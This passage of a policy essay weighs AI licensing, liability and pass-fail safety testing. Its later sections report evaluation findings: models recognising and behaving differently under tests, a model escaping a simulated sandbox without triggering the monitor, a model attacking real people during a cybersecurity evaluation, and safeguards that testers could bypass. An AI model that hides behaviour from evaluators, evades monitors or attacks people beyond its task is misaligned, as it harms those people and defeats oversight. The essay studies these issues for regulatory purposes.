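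The hardest objection to answer is that developers can evade licensing. A developer in another country can publish a model's parameters without US government approval, and Americans can download them. Blumenthal and Hawley's bill counts the release of an open model as deployment, but that does little against a developer with no staff or assets in the United States.

Licensing could still be useful if the most dangerous abilities appear first in American models. Holding those models back would give software companies and hospitals time to fix weaknesses before foreign or open models caught up. Giving trusted partners early access serves the same purpose. The benefit depends on the size of the American lead. A 30-day review would fit easily within a six-month lead, but if the lead were only two weeks, a competitor might take the market before the review ended.

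### Liability instead of permission

Some people would rather make AI companies pay for the harm they cause than make them get permission to release a model. Under strict liability, a company has to compensate victims even if it was careful. Under a duty of care, it has to pay only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Both rules let the company release its model without waiting and give it a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

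American courts may already be moving in this direction. Reason describes two lawsuits that could clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care. Both concern teenagers who took their own lives after forming close relationships with chatbots. The Senate draft of September 2026 would put such a duty into federal law alongside the power to block models, so its negotiators evidently don't see the two as alternatives.

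Liability works best when a victim can show who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. Both conditions may fail in a catastrophe. Suppose that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €1 trillion of damage, and that the developer is worth €100 billion. The expected damage to society is:

0.001 × €1 trillion = €1 billion

The developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is:

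0.001 × €100 billion = €100 million

A €500 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth having, but the threat of a lawsuit would not persuade the company to pay for it. Compulsory insurance could give the company more reason to pay, if any insurer would cover such a loss. For smaller and more frequent harms, such as bad medical advice, liability looks much more promising than a licence.

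In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such lawsuits easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after member states and the Parliament failed to agree on it. Calls to revive it followed in October 2026.

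Part of the gap will close on 9 December 2026, when new EU rules on defective products begin to apply to software, including AI. A victim will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim compensation under the rules, for harms such as injury and damaged property. A hospital that lost money in a cyberattack could not use them to claim compensation from the developer whose model the attackers had used.

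## Could a regulator set a pass-fail test for these models?

A regulator could write a pass-fail test for a few narrow dangers, but nobody yet knows how to write one for everything the AI Act calls systemic risk. Approval and licensing depend on such a test. Without one, an official would make the same open-ended judgement the provider makes now, but with less knowledge of the model.

A fixed standard of this kind needs four things:

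- a defined harm;
- a measure that tracks the danger of that harm;
- a threshold on the measure;
- a test that neither the model nor its maker can distort.

### From a harm to a score

A pass-fail test requires a harm that people can recognise and count. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is far too broad for that. The FRONTIER Act is better because it uses deaths and damage from a single incident, but testers can't count these before an incident happens. They have to measure something that would come earlier, such as whether the model can perform a task an attacker would need.

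A test score is only as useful as the link between the task and the harm. In cybersecurity the link is fairly close, because a model that breaks into a realistic copy of a network could probably break into the network itself. For biological weapons, testers cannot safely have a model carry out the real task, so they test its knowledge and planning and infer the risk from the results. For the manipulation of whole populations, experts would struggle to agree on what to measure.

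Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a model is. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to a prompt's format, with no change in meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. If a regulator allowed a model to comply with at most 10% of such requests, the model could pass or fail because of the format alone. The regulator could test many formats and count the worst result, which would cost more but require no new science.

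### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose that a failure means a useful answer to a request that the safeguards should have blocked. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. The last column of the table applies it to 10 million harmful requests.

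| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures possible at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

A provider can still make its case after one failure, but the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the provider needs over 50% more tests to reach the same bound as with no failures.

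Running three million tests is practical if a computer can mark the answers. If an expert has to spend five minutes on each, the marking takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. No calculation can settle which row of the table is good enough, because that depends on how much harm the failures could do. Ten usable plans for a biological attack could be a catastrophe, even though thirty thousand rude answers would only be a nuisance.

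### Why real use breaks the calculation

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that test cases are independent of one another and typical of what users will ask, but neither assumption holds for a public model.

Testers often write a few scenarios and then vary them. If 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 scenarios, and the model treats every version of a scenario alike, the testers have really run 50 tests:

3 ÷ 50 = 6%

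The bound is twenty times as high as it looked.

Attackers make the second assumption fail more badly. Suppose a trick defeats the safeguards every time, but ordinary users would stumble on it only once in 10 million requests. Three million random tests would probably miss it. If someone then posts it online, the failure rate is 100% for everyone who copies it.

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, reports that every system the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested could be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. A rule of "no known bypass" would therefore have failed every model, whereas a minimum number of expert hours would have distinguished well-protected models from poorly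 protected ones. Hours of effort are a better measure of resistance to attack than a failure rate, but the regulator would still have to specify how skilled the attackers are, and better AI tools could reduce the hours needed.

A model's behaviour also depends on what it is connected to and how people use it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a deployed model usually works alongside other models, data sources and software, and that tests before release cannot fully predict how the whole system will behave. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) adds that even a flawless evaluation covers a single moment, while users keep finding new uses. A regulator would therefore need to put an expiry date on any pass.

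### A certificate for the failure rate

Levy and Perl propose separating the political choice from the measurement. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool would then calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, without access to the system's inner workings. The system would pass if that bound were below the acceptable probability.

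Their main tool, RoMA, suits systems that sort inputs into categories, such as "obstacle" and "clear road". It works like this:

1. Take one input and make many randomly altered copies, with a cap on the size of the alterations.
2. Run each copy and record how confident the system is in its favourite wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and try to transform them if they don't.
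4. Use the curve to calculate how often the score would rise far enough to cause an error.

This takes far fewer tests than the 3 ÷ n rule because the tool estimates the frequency of failures from near misses. But the estimate relies on the assumption that the curve still fits far out in its tail, where there may be no observations.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats the procedure for random inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin of error from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. To be 95% sure that the true average is no more than t above the measured one, the formula requires about 1.5 ÷ t² inputs:

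t = 1%: about 15,000 inputs

t = one in a million: about 1.5 trillion inputs

So the saving applies around each input but disappears when the certificate has to cover a whole category to a very strict limit.

Levy and Perl compare RoMA with an exact method on networks of about 300 neurons, built for avoiding aircraft collisions. RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. They also apply their procedure to an automatic braking system as a proof of concept. The networks in the comparison are tiny compared with a frontier model.

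Other obstacles may matter more than size. RoMA treats failures as random accidents and is not presented as a measure of deliberate attacks, which are among the main worries about the models covered by Article 55. The bell curve also doesn't always fit, and Levy and Perl give the example of language models reading text with random typing errors. Nor is there a single right answer against which RoMA could score a chatbot's reply to a chemistry question. The certificate looks promising for many high-risk AI systems. Separating the roles would be useful even without the certificate, because the Code leaves both to the provider.

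### What testers fail to find

It is much easier for a test to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers didn't find the right prompt, give it the right tools or train it enough for the task. Researchers call bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

GPT-4o's performance badly understated what pretraining of the same quality could support. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares it with o3, a later OpenAI model. The two had learned to predict text about equally well in pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

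A regulator would therefore have to specify the testing effort as well as the score, such as how many hours experts spend, which tools they may connect to the model and whether they may retrain it. Otherwise a provider could pass by testing less thoroughly. The Code partly does this by requiring testers to match the attackers in a scenario, but it lets the company decide how much effort that takes.

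### Models that suspect a test

Models may also behave better when they think someone is watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) collects results from its tests of frontier models before release. 凤凰网 reports that in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

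In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever the thought of a test occurs to it. Only 4% of the tests would then reveal anything about its conduct in real use. After 1,000 clean tests, that leaves 40, and the bound becomes:

3 ÷ 40 = 7.5%

The true effect is probably smaller, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found them in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. If the model behaved perfectly in all of those, 570 of 1,000 tests would still count and the bound would be about 0.5%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even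 its direction, and a regulator couldn't correct the score without one.

Another of AISI's experiments shows how much depends on the way testers count. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without an alert. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. AISI left out the episodes in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. Counting those as well gives:

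(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 16%

With a limit of 20%, the model would fail on AISI's figure and pass on the lower one. AISI's figure is the better guide to what a model can do if someone persuades it to try, and the lower figure to how often it tries and succeeds without being caught. The monitoring program also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Testers often learn of a model's suspicions by reading its written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable source. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the test had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some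 properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

A failed test can be informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real. A fail is therefore much more trustworthy than a pass, which is a problem for a rule that releases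 a model because it passed.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants AI companies to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = the average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to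 people.

The measure is attractive because it is a single number that a company can calculate straight after pretraining, so a limit could also cover models that never reach the market. A model that has only learned to predict text is also presumably less likely to change its behavior because it is being tested.

Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which the AI Act's count of operations does not capture. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

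Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) sets them out:

- Perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137 against o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
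- Companies could game it. A change in training methods might worsen the number without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to recent incidents.

The record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity cap set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight models, capability at a constant perplexity still grows about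 half as fast as it does at the frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Gaming is harder to assess. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot that but might miss a subtler version. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because an imperfect limit would slow development and companies could improve it later. They also warn that companies would keep finding better methods under the cap and could leap ahead once it lifted.

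Kaplan wants to track other measures alongside loss, including a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would be better than tracking loss alone, though evasion is the hardest of these to test.

A more basic problem with using perplexity for release decisions is that it does not measure any harm. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. A safety test needs such predictions, though a speed limit does not, because its purpose is to gain time.

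*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already raised a similar concern about laws that assume larger pretraining runs are what make models more capable. Caputo wrote it when progress in pretraining seemed to be slowing. The figures for 2026 contradict that, but the concern still applies to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

### The case for setting a number anyway

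Regulators in other industries have set numerical safety targets despite uncertainty. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. If other accidents kill about 5 people in 10,000 each year, that is an added risk of one in 2 million a year. The commission uses the goal to guide its rules, not to decide individual licences. Levy and Perl note that in aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

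Nobody has tested an aircraft for that long. By the 3 ÷ n rule it would take three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years. Engineers calculate such figures from the parts. If an aircraft has three independent control channels, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion

AI developers also stack safeguards, but they can't multiply the failure rates in this way, because an attacker who gets past one safeguard may have learned how to get past the next. No one knows the failure rates of a model's internal parts either.

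Even in aviation, a target for the failure rate doesn't protect against failures that nobody listed. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's standard. The software in the two 737 MAX crashes broadly did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous, so the claim holds for those crashes only in a narrow sense.

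Still, supporters of a fixed standard have a good reply to most of the difficulties in testing. If nobody can show that a model is safe enough, the regulator can refuse it, just as an inconclusive trial keeps a medicine off the market. On this view, the regulator should keep the standard even when tests are weak, because the risk of refusal gives the developer a reason to pay for better ones.

That reply amounts to a ban if it applies to every model, because no developer could prove that a general-purpose model has a one-in-a-million failure rate against determined attackers. It becomes workable if the regulator first asks whether the model can do the dangerous tasks. A model could pass without proof about its safeguards if it failed those tasks by a wide margin after testers had spent a fixed budget trying to make it succeed. If the model could do the tasks, its developer would have to show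 that its safeguards hold out for a set number of expert hours. An inconclusive result would count as a fail. A regulator could write such a rule for cyberattacks now, with numbers that experts would dispute but could apply. Writing one for loss of control would be much harder, because a model that detects signs of a test might hide the behaviour that testers are looking for.

### What this means for Article 55

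People who think the science of testing is too young consider the open wording of Article 55 sensible, because a pass mark written into law today would give companies a reason to train their models to meet it. But the same argument could be used to delay a pass mark indefinitely, since somebody can always call the tests immature.

Those who would set a standard now object that Article 55 has no rule for inconclusive assessments, so they don't stop a release. A harmonised standard or a revised Code could supply such a rule, along with limits for the few dangers that can be measured. Even a provider that complied another way would then have an official figure to argue against.

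A regulator could make a smaller change without new science by setting a common minimum for the safety margin, which each company now chooses for itself.
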